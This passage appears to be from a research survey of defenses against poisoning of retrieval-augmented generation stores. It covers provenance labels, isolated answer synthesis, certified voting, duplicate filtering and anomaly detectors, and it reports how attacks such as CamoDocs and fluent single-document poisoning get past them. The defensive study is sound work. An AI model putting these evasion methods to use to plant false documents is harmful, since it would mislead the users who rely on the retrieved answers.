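A system can also put source labels in the prompt so that the generator can weight each document by its source. He's thesis cites a test of this against GRAGPoison, an attack on graph-based systems. The poisoned text stayed in the prompt, but adding credibility labels to the store's entries cut the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%.

Asking the model to judge credibility may help less. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment included no planted documents, so it is weak evidence about attacks. A cleaner test would vary only the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this by attributing equally plausible facts to sources such as governments, newspapers and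 social media, and controlling for the order in which they appear.

Models respond to information about sources, as they did to AuthChain's forged authorities and to the labels in the RAGForensics repair test. But an attacker can write labels too, so trusted labels have to come from the store's own records, and the prompt has to separate them clearly from the document's text.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the writer

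A labeled document can still persuade the generator. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among four components so that the one writing the answer never reads the retrieved documents:

- The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, each with its source. A sentence about research demonstrating that the herb coltsfoot supports sleep becomes "coltsfoot, supports, sleep".
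- The auditor reads only these claims and rejects the risky ones.
- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

The auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

I(c) is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it. S(c) is its support, the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails, but if half the other claims agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes. A true claim that appears in only one document gets the same score as an equally influential false claim with no support.

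Across five datasets with about 50 questions each, Cordon-MAS lowered attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%. On two of the datasets, telling an ordinary model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text lowered attack success only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes identified a contradiction while reasoning but still accepted the false claim.

The main drawback of Cordon-MAS is that it often refuses to answer. It answered only 60% of clean questions, and 40% on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining documents that the extractor reads separately. Out of 100 clean questions, it would answer about 49 correctly and 11 incorrectly and refuse 40, while the ordinary system would answer 53 correctly and 47 incorrectly. Cordon-MAS also takes 2.2 times as long and costs 2.8 times as much.

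The 2.1% figure may be too low. On SciFact, attack success was 2.0% in the main sample but 26.5% in another sample of 100 questions. The design also assumes that poisoned documents can't manipulate the extractor that reads them. The claims that reach the synthesizer still contain short pieces of text derived from the documents, and they can be false even with the rhetoric removed.

The most important assumption is that the attacker can't supply the supporting evidence. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported one another, the auditor accepted the documents' claims 70.3% of the time. Attacks using five CorruptRAG documents per question still succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact after the researchers added a plausibility check to the auditor. They conclude that a system facing this kind of attack needs outside evidence that documents can be trusted, such as provenance.

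### Closed, semi-open and open stores

The table shows how each measure would probably work in the three kinds of store. Only some of these combinations have been tested directly.

| Measure | Closed | Semi-open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permission | Keeps outsiders out, but not insiders | Identifies the account, but there are many accounts to steal | The operator has no control over who publishes |
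| Signatures and manifests | Practical, if staff approve updates quickly | Practical for official files, but too slow for every comment or ticket | Would exclude almost every page |
| Trust weights | Little use when all documents have the same status | Can rank reviewed pages above customer messages | Depend on search rank or a site's reputation |
| Labels shown to the generator | Useful for edition and date | Useful for separating staff from customers | Usually identify the site, but not always the author |
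| Cordon-MAS | May refuse when only one document states a rule | Works best when several independent people cover a subject | Vulnerable to groups of false pages that agree |

A compromised trusted contributor defeats most of the checks in a closed store. The false document arrives through an authorized account with a valid signature, so it gets the same trust weight and label as everything else. Requiring a second person to approve each document would help, because the attacker would need to compromise or deceive both people. Provenance also helps with cleanup after a false document is found. If the contributor planted ten documents and a user reports one, the operator can use the signatures to find the other nine and remove them all.

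In a semi-open store, the system needs to label each chunk with its writer as well as its store. A ticket system may hold an engineer's diagnosis and a customer's message in the same record. If both chunks carry only the label "internal support database", the customer's message looks as trustworthy as the engineer's diagnosis.

On the open web, a page may have no verifiable author. A strict signature check would reject nearly every honest page, so in practice a search tool has to rely on the site's reputation. This works poorly on sites where anyone can post. A Reddit comment comes from a well-known domain, but the domain's reputation is no evidence of the commenter's reliability. Even a verified author may be wrong or lying. Germain published his hot-dog hoax under his own name on his own website, so a perfect provenance check would have confirmed its origin.

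Labels in agent memory need to identify the original source of the information, not just the last writer. If an assistant reads a false preference in an email and saves it as a note, a label naming only the assistant is accurate but doesn't show where the preference came from. The label has to name the email, and so does the label on every later note based on that preference. The agent could then check with the user before acting on an instruction that originally came from a stranger.

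## Requiring agreement among retrieved documents

A false document from a compromised trusted account can pass every provenance check, but it may still contradict other documents on the same subject. Consensus defenses check for such contradictions. Ordinary RAG systems also give the model several documents, but the model reads them together, so one document can include text that discredits the others, such as a claim that it updates them.

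### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by having the model read each passage separately. Their system, RobustRAG, normally retrieves ten passages and gives them to the model one at a time, each with the question. The model answers from that passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A poisoned passage can therefore determine only one of the ten responses.

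The system then has to combine the responses. A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text it would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG offers two alternatives: counting keywords and combining token probabilities.

For keyword counting, the system extracts the important words and phrases from each response. It counts each keyword once per response, so a passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It then drops keywords that fall below a threshold and asks the model to answer from the rest, without the passages. In the paper's settings for short answers, if n passages produce something other than "I don't know", the threshold is

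threshold = the smaller of 0.2 × n and 3

If all ten passages produce an answer, the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least two responses, so it drops a false answer that comes from only one passage. If five or fewer produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so the false answer stays on the list the model chooses from.

Combining token probabilities works better for longer answers. The model writes one answer a token at a time, and at each step it computes the next token's probabilities separately for each passage. The system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to the total of the token it favors. When the two highest totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

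### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the quality of the answer to a given question. If at most k′ of the k retrieved passages are corrupt, then

quality of the answer ≥ τ

whatever the corrupt passages contain and wherever they rank. For factual questions, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A certificate with τ = 1 means that no attacker within the limit can make the system answer that question wrongly. With τ = 0, there is no guarantee, although a real attack might still fail.

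Suppose a multiple-choice vote uses ten passages, one corrupt and nine genuine. If five genuine passages support the correct answer, three support another and one gives no answer, the correct answer leads by two votes. The corrupt passage can add only one vote to the competing answer, so the correct answer is certain to win. If the genuine vote is five to four, the attacker can force a tie and the certificate fails. In general, the correct answer's lead among the genuine passages must exceed k′. For keyword counting, the researchers list every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive, generate an answer from each set, and take the worst.

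The table shows results for two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, when one of ten passages from Google Search is corrupt. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| News, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Certified accuracy is a worst case, and the attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran did much less damage. On the short-answer questions, attacks with one corrupt passage succeeded 37% to 97% of the time against an ordinary RAG system and 3% to 15% of the time against RobustRAG. Depending on the task and method, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

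The published procedure for certifying keyword counts covers only keywords from genuine passages, so it seems to miss a false keyword that survives because few passages produced an answer. The certified figures for that method may therefore be too high, although the separate procedure for token probabilities gave similar figures.

The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't get more than k′ passages into the results, and whether that holds depends on the retriever. Genuine passages that contain the answer must also outnumber the corrupt ones. When the researchers allowed five corrupt passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero.

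### A vote among five passages

If a system retrieves four clean passages and one poisoned one, and the model outputs "I don't know" for each clean passage that lacks the correct answer, the outcome depends on how many clean passages contain it.

| Clean passages with the correct answer | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | At least 2 to 1 | Correct answer |
| One | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| None | 0 to 1 | False answer |

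*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the correct answer. If each clean passage independently has a 30% chance of containing it, a vote among five passages, one of them poisoned, gives the correct answer 35% of the time, a tie 41% of the time and the false answer 24% of the time. With ten passages, one of them poisoned, the vote gives the correct answer 80% of the time, a tie 16% of the time and the false answer 4% of the time.

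RobustRAG's certified accuracy rose with the number of retrieved passages, k, although more slowly above ten. But the passages aren't really independent, and additional ones may not contain the fact in question. Dozens of pages give the height of Mount Everest, while a company's refund period may appear in only one policy document. A single poisoned document is the easiest case for voting on a well-covered fact, because two correct passages outvote it. If the fact has only one source, the best possible result is a tie, however many passages the system retrieves.

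ReliabilityRAG breaks ties by search rank, so an attacker whose document ranks first wins the tie. Shen and colleagues designed the system partly because they thought RobustRAG lost too much information by reducing responses to keywords or token probabilities. ReliabilityRAG keeps whole documents and uses a separate model to detect contradictions. That model scored about 91% on a standard contradiction test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it might miss the contradiction in a carefully worded forgery.

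Voting can also block real updates. On the day a company extends its refund period, its document store may contain one new page and four old ones, so the old answer wins four votes to one. Forged updates lose in the same way, which is why voting is effective against them. Giving newer pages more weight would help with real updates, provided the dates came from the store's own records.

Questions that need facts from two documents are another problem, because neither document gives the full answer. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that one passage could answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and running the defense on each.

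### Adding the model's own knowledge

When the retrieved passages can't settle a question, a system can also consult what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, does this in three steps:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It groups this passage with the retrieved ones according to which agree, and sets irrelevant passages aside. Labels show which text came from memory and which from the search.
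3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups seem, and picks one.

In one example, the question was who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document fell into the same group. Four others named Jason Lee, and the system chose him because several sources agreed.

Wang and colleagues designed AstuteRAG to handle poor search results rather than attackers. On 19.2% of the questions in their sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers with and without retrieval, and one of the two was correct. The answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts, so always trusting the same source would have been right about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly about 80% of the time.

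*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defends against poisoning in two stages. Documents written for the same attack tend to have similar embeddings, so the first stage splits the retrieved documents into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously tight one. A lone poisoned document has no similar ones to cluster with, and deleting its cluster could remove genuine documents, so TrustRAG keeps a cluster if its documents share little wording. In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows, compares this with the remaining documents, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

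The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, which read five documents per question.

| Poisoned documents among the five | No defense | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against five poisoned documents, but when there is only one, most of the protection comes from the second stage, which uses the model's memory. On GPT-4o, clustering alone lowered the one-document attack's success rate only from 39% to 35%, and adding the second stage lowered it to 4%. *DenialRAG* tested stronger one-document attacks and found that some succeeded against each of RobustRAG, TrustRAG and AstuteRAG.

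### New and private facts

These results come mostly from questions the model could have answered without retrieval. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, given no documents, correctly answered 90% of their Natural Questions sample and 94% of their MS MARCO sample. A defense could score well on such questions by ignoring the document store.

The model's memory is much less useful on obscure subjects. In Wang and colleagues' tests without retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 82% of general trivia questions but only 30% of questions about little-known people and things. Its memory would contain nothing about an unpublished company policy.

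If the model has no relevant memory, the check can use only the retrieved documents, and there may be nothing to contradict a single poisoned one. If the model remembers last year's price, it may reject the correct new price as a forgery. A mistaken memory can even match the poisoned document and make its false claim look better supported. A defense based on the model's memory is therefore weakest for new and private facts, which are the usual reason to build a RAG system.

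### Copies that look like agreement

Voting assumes that each passage provides separate evidence, but neighboring chunks of a document often overlap, so one document can sometimes get two votes. If the retriever returns two chunks containing the same false sentence, the correct answer needs three votes to win. RobustRAG's k′ counts passages, so an operator who expects one poisoned document should either set k′ above 1 or allow each document only one vote.

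Separate documents can also depend on the same source. A grading guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines independence by where the evidence originated rather than by the number of outlets. By that definition, two reporters who each gather their own facts about an event are independent, but two newspapers that reprint the same press release are not.

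News articles from different outlets often share a source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample covered only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many matches. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated material.

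The researchers then tested whether copies persuade language models, using false claims about invented people so that the models had no relevant knowledge. When shown three identical reports from different outlets instead of one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims, up from 6%, and phi4, another small model, accepted 90%, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report. Telling the models that the reports were all reprints of one story made no significant difference to the two small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when told this.

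The apparent number of outlets also mattered. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. This fits the SearchGEO result on Gemini 3 Flash, where a seemingly unrelated page helped the attacker more than a repeated one. But evidence on exact repetition is mixed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one study in which repetition from a single source swayed models as much as real agreement, and another in which duplicating a passage did not change overall accuracy.

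An attacker with one document can also benefit when other people repeat its claim, as happened with bixonimania.

One solution is to show the model a single report from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles. Before filtering, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. Afterwards it accepted 9% when the extra reports were copies, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewording also added invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

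Finding the copies is the hard part. A detector based on shared wording recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions rewritten by language models. A second detector, which checked whether a report named any new people, places or organizations, caught most of these rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source. Neither detector helps when separate sites publish the same lie without copying one another.

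Removing copies can also cost the correct answer its majority. Two reprints of an accurate agency story outvote one poisoned document, but if the system counts the story once, the vote is tied. Whether it should do so depends on how much the second report adds. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this, which assumes that the reports have normally distributed errors of equal variance. If the correlation between the errors of any two reports is ρ, then k reports are worth

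k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Five exact copies have a correlation of 1 and are worth one report. Five articles with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, so counting them once would discard some real evidence.

Shao and colleagues tested this on newer models by telling them to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, but it moved their estimates further from the mathematically correct probability when reports from the same source had independent errors. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent, though it improved them when the reports were exact copies. The problems were artificial, with every report 65% reliable, but they suggest that a blanket instruction to count each source once can make estimates worse when the reports aren't copies.

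### Searching for better evidence

Voting can't recover a correct answer that the first search failed to find. ShieldRAG therefore uses the first search to collect candidate answers and a second to check them. It first drops documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, since a planted document often copies the question. The model then answers from each remaining document separately, and the system writes a new search query for each answer. The second search excludes the documents that produced the candidates, so a lone poisoned document can't confirm its own claim. Finally, the model filters the new evidence and combines it with what it learned in training.

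The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with one poisoned document per question, using 100 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Correct, no retrieval | Correct, ordinary RAG | Correct, ShieldRAG | Attack success, ordinary RAG | Attack success, ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56% | 50% | 64% | 33% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | 81% | 61% | 84% | 22% | 3% |
| MS MARCO | 82% | 73% | 87% | 20% | 5% |

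ShieldRAG blocked most of the attacks, but it was only 3 to 8 points more accurate than the model with no documents at all. Its attack success rates were within 3 points of TrustRAG's at this poison budget, and its advantage grew with the number of poisoned documents. It needs about nine model calls per question and takes nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG. None of the three attacks tested was a claimed update. Wei, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the documents from the second search may be neither independent nor harmless.

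Socrates-RAG makes the second search more specific by identifying an unsettled fact that would decide between the competing answers, then searching for a record of that fact. If two pages disagree about where a document is archived, repeating the question may only return more copies of the false claim. Searching for the signed register that assigns documents to archives could settle the disagreement. The system may search twice, reading three results each time, and it declines to answer if it can't find a deciding record.

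Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) tested *Socrates-RAG* on 48 fictional cases in which the first documents included coordinated pages supporting a false answer. An official record with the correct answer was elsewhere in the store. The comparison system used the same model and number of searches but wrote ordinary queries. Socrates-RAG answered 45 cases correctly (93.8%) and the comparison system 38 (79.2%). Both solved all 24 cases that needed one record, so the difference came entirely from the 24 that needed two, where Socrates-RAG could use what it learned from the first record to search for the second.

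The sample was small: of 48 cases, Socrates-RAG did better on eight, worse on one and equally well on 39. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.039), or 7% if one of the eight had been a tie. Ordinary follow-up searches accounted for most of the benefit. They solved 38 cases, while Socrates-RAG generated 1.8 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long.

RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which ran no further searches, answered none of the 48 cases correctly. The test was designed to produce this result by using fictional facts and leaving the deciding record out of the first documents retrieved. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, while TrustRAG declined to answer in half the cases, and this difference is more informative than the scores.

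Both second-search methods need correct evidence that they can find. A closed store may well contain a signed register or a master price list, and its operator can record which document takes precedence. On the open web, an attacker can publish a page that looks like an official record. Zhao, Zou and Liu did not test their system against forged records designed to match its searches.

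## Spotting poisoned documents by their statistical traces

Consensus checks need other documents that give the correct answer, and these often don't exist for private facts. An anomaly detector can work without them because it looks for patterns that attacks tend to leave in a document's wording, retrieval scores or similarity to other documents. It measures only how unusual a document is, so it can miss a false document that looks ordinary and flag a genuine one that looks odd.

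| Signal | Why poison may show it | Poison that may not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural wording | A search for high-scoring words can produce gibberish | Text from a language model |
| Copied question | Copying the question raises the retrieval score | Text that covers the subject in other words |
| Unusually high retrieval score | The text closely matches one question | Several planted passages with equally high scores |
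| Tight cluster | Several passages repeat the same claim | A single document |
| Retrieval for many unrelated questions | The attacker wants broad reach | A document written for one question |

### Unnatural wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30. Gibberish scores much higher.

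*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Genuine Natural Questions passages averaged 28.4, and strings made by Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 847. A filter that flagged anything above 50 caught 94.2% of those strings.

The same filter caught only 8.7% of the documents from Qian's own attack, which plants one fluent document per question. Nearly 5% of genuine passages score above 50, so the filter flagged these documents only slightly more often than ordinary text. The poisoned documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and Llama-2-7B endorsed the false answer to 57.5%. A stricter filter wouldn't help much, because when Qian limited the documents to a perplexity of 30, close to the genuine average, they still reached the top ten for 76.3% of questions.

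Other checks did somewhat better. A GPT-4 filter caught 14.2% of the fluent poisoned documents, and two detectors that learn from examples caught 32% to 34%. Human readers flagged 14.7% of the poisoned documents and 7.3% of genuine passages, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

Results for PoisonedRAG conflict. Qian's filter caught 78.6% of the passages in a re-implementation of the attack. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested the original passages and caught none at their threshold. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages would have caught 19% of the poisoned ones. The re-implemented passages had an average perplexity of 413, so the two studies probably tested very different text.

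### One high score among ordinary ones

A passage that copies the question may score far above the genuine passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors based on this difference, one measuring the gap between the top five retrieval scores and the other measuring how widely they varied. They set each detector's threshold on 500 clean questions, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. When a detector's measurement exceeded its threshold, the system declined to answer.

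They then planted one or five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 questions per dataset. The table shows how many successful attacks each detector stopped. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response.

| Detector | HotpotQA, one passage | HotpotQA, five passages | Natural Questions, one passage | Natural Questions, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
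| Score variation | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The detectors failed against the larger attack because they look for passages whose scores differ from the rest. If four genuine passages score about 1.2 and a poisoned one scores 1.9, the poisoned passage stands out by 0.7. But if the attacker plants five such passages, they fill the top five with scores near 1.9, and none stands out. On HotpotQA, the five planted passages took all five places for every question.

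The result didn't depend on the generator, the length limit for passages, or the use of dot products instead of cosines. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the score-gap detector stopped 78 of 80 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one passage and none of 100 with five.

Five poisoned passages leave a different trace, an unusually high minimum score among the top five. Dahal and Xiong also included a detector that treated a low minimum score as suspicious. It rated the sets of five poisoned passages as less suspicious than almost every clean set, so the opposite rule would have separated them almost perfectly. They didn't reverse the rule after seeing this, because that would have tuned the detector to the attack. An operator could use both rules from the start, but would get more false alarms.

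The one-passage result may be weaker on Natural Questions because genuine passages match its questions better. A single genuine passage seldom matches a whole HotpotQA question, so a copy of the question stands out more there.

Detection by score gaps also worked less well against a subtler attack, in which one planted passage was meant to mislead the model only when combined with a genuine one. The detector stopped 10 of 27 otherwise successful attacks with the Contriever retriever and none of 18 with BGE.

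### Clusters of similar passages

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 900 sets of search results that each contained several poisoned passages. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones.

GuardRAG, their defense, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. It then scores every group C that has at least three passages:

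suspicion = cos(q, μ) × log(|C| + 1) ÷ σ

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the center of the group, |C| is the number of passages in it and σ is their average distance from the center. A large, tight group that closely matches the question scores highest. For example, five passages with a cosine of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.2 score about 8.1, while three with a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5 score about 2.2. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring group and passes the remaining passages to the generator.

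GuardRAG lowered the success rate of attacks using five PoisonedRAG passages per question from 77–87% to 2–8% on Llama-2-13B, depending on the dataset. An attacker who could test passages against the defense succeeded 23% of the time on HotpotQA.

One poisoned document can't form a group of three by itself. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents. GuardRAG could even help the attacker in that case. It has no minimum suspicion score, so it deletes a group whenever one is large enough. If three genuine passages form a group without the poisoned document, GuardRAG deletes them and keeps the poisoned document.

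Genuine passages sometimes form such groups. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine passages. Accuracy was 72% with the paraphrases and 90% without them.

The number of poisoned documents therefore affects cluster detection in roughly the opposite way to what Dahal and Xiong found for score gaps. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CamoDocs* using TrustRAG, which also removes tight clusters. The CorruptRAG attack succeeded 30.0% of the time with one poisoned document per question and 8.3% of the time with ten, because the additional documents made the cluster easier to detect. An operator who doesn't know how many documents an attacker will plant can't rely on either score gaps or clusters alone.

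### Retrieval for too many questions

Habler and colleagues' detector finds hubs by running 10,000 sample queries and counting how often each item appears in the top twenty. It then compares each count with the median, which a few extreme hubs can't shift much. It also measures how evenly an item's retrievals are spread across subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hubs built for all subjects scored 0.92, while hubs built for one subject scored 0.06.

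The researchers report results for a fixed alert budget, the share of the store that staff will review. They planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, nine of the items reviewed were planted hubs, a recall of 90%. Doubling the budget added the tenth hub but raised the number of false alarms from one to ten. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

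Hubs built for one subject were easier to miss. In a test with 15 harmless general hubs and ten planted single-subject ones, the harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list. Limiting the sample queries to the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs, but staff wouldn't know in advance which subject was targeted, so they would have to scan every subject separately.

A document written for one question isn't a hub, so this detector would miss most of the one-document attacks that did best at changing answers, such as CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE.

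### The question inside the test poison

A detector's results depend on the poison used to test it. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the targeted question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and confirmed that 8 used poison containing the question. Another 5 used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. A detector can do well on such tests by detecting only the giveaway.

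Researchers built a check that looks almost only for a copy of the question in each passage. On the Natural Questions dataset, it caught all the PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones. When the researchers deleted the question from each poisoned passage and changed nothing else, the check missed 88% of them.

They also tested question deletion against their own implementation of RAGuard, a published filter that examines a passage's wording and its similarity to the question. Deleting the question raised the filter's miss rate from 19% to 76%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. The deletion barely hurt retrieval, since 93% of the edited passages still reached the top ten. But the store had only 24,295 documents, and fewer edited passages would reach the top ten in a store of millions.

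Filtering out copied questions can still be worthwhile. In Jung and colleagues' tests on three open models, such a filter kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection below 12% on every dataset. It would probably catch MONOLOGUE too, since that attack uses the question as the document's title. Attackers can leave the question out, but their documents may then be retrieved less often. In another of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, an average of 4.8 out of five poisoned passages reached Contriever's top five with the question included, compared with 2.4 without it.

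False alarms may be a bigger problem than these tests suggest, because genuine help pages often use common questions as headings. Kumar and Sahaym's simple check, which also gives some weight to partial overlap, flagged 30% of clean passages in a collection of financial documents.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But a deployed detector has to accept or reject each document, usually by comparing the document's suspicion score with a fixed threshold.

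Suppose a detector scores clean documents below 0.1 and poisoned ones at 0.9, and flags any document that scores above 0.5. If an attacker changes the poisoned documents so that they score 0.3, the detector misses all of them, but the AUROC is still 1 because they still rank above every clean document.

Kumar and Sahaym got a similar result with their own detector. It caught every poisoned document in a medical collection, where the poison was much shorter than the genuine text. They then padded the poison to a normal length with scrambled words. The detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at its fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of clean documents reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. The same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage from zero to 82.7%.

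One detector had learned to treat short documents as poison, so padded poisoned documents looked safe. A different algorithm trained on the same features missed none of the padded documents, so this kind of failure is avoidable. Each test used only 40 questions, however. AUROC alone can't reveal the problem, and 12 of the 21 evaluations in the survey reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense used.

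### Attacks designed to avoid detection

CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, plants ten documents per question. It avoids copying the question and makes the documents less similar to one another. The table compares it with PoisonedRAG, also with ten documents, on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG success | CamoDocs success |
|---|---|---|
| Copied-question filter | 7.6% | 75.2% |
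| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% |

CamoDocs also got past the copied-question filter with newer commercial models, succeeding 75.5% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. TrustRAG gave better protection, but it can discard too much genuine evidence. On questions about fictional news, with no attack, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents and lowered accuracy from 29% to 6%.

Leaving the question out of the poisoned documents reduced CamoDocs' success more on other datasets. On MS MARCO, it succeeded only 27.7% of the time against the copied-question filter. Adding the question back raised its success against a different anomaly detector from 24.5% to 69.8%, but the copied-question filter then stopped most of the attacks.

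CamoDocs documents aren't fluent. Their average perplexity is about 400, so a perplexity filter might catch many that the other filters miss. Qian's documents, by contrast, read almost like ordinary text. The two attacks show that a poisoned document can lack any one of several common traces, but not that it can avoid all of them at once.

### False alarms when poison is rare

As with TRACE, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose one document in a store of a million is poisoned. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag

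999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 genuine documents.

In a collection of one million documents with one poisoned, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms. If it also catches the poisoned document, about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 167 hours. At the 5% rate that partly restored the performance of Kumar and Sahaym's detector, there would be about 50,000 false alarms.

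False alarms are much less of a burden in a small store. A closed library of 2,000 policies would produce about 20, which one person could check in a morning. A semi-open store or a large web collection needs a far lower false-positive rate, or a signal that genuine documents almost never show.

Hubs may provide such a signal. Habler and colleagues ran their detector on a million web passages from MS MARCO, none of them planted. Reviewing the highest-scoring 0.1% would have meant checking 1,000 genuine passages. But no passage scored as high as 10, while planted hubs in the other collections scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have produced no false alarms on MS MARCO, although the researchers didn't test whether it would catch a hub planted there.

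Checking passages when a user asks a question also improves the odds, because a poisoned document can trigger the detector every time the system retrieves it. Suppose the system receives 10,000 questions a day and, as in the earlier example, retrieves the poisoned document for 19 of them. A score-gap detector that worked as well as it did on HotpotQA would catch all or nearly all 19 retrievals, but it would also wrongly block the answers to about 100 other questions. About one alarm in six would be real, and all the real ones would involve the same document, which would make it easier for staff to find. At the Natural Questions detection rate, the detector would raise as many false alarms, but only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

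## How the defenses compare on the same attacks

Most defenses do well in the papers that introduce them, but those results can't be compared directly to find the best one. Even the success rate of an undefended attack varies between papers. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions targets in its original tests. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% using the original code with a different generator. The table adds three more undefended results for the same attack and dataset.

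| Tested by | Planted documents per question | Generator | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | The false answer appears | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | A model judges that the answer is the false one | 62% |
| *DenialRAG* | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | The false answer appears | 56% |
| Qian | 1 | Llama 2 7B | A model judges that the answer endorses the false claim | 48% |
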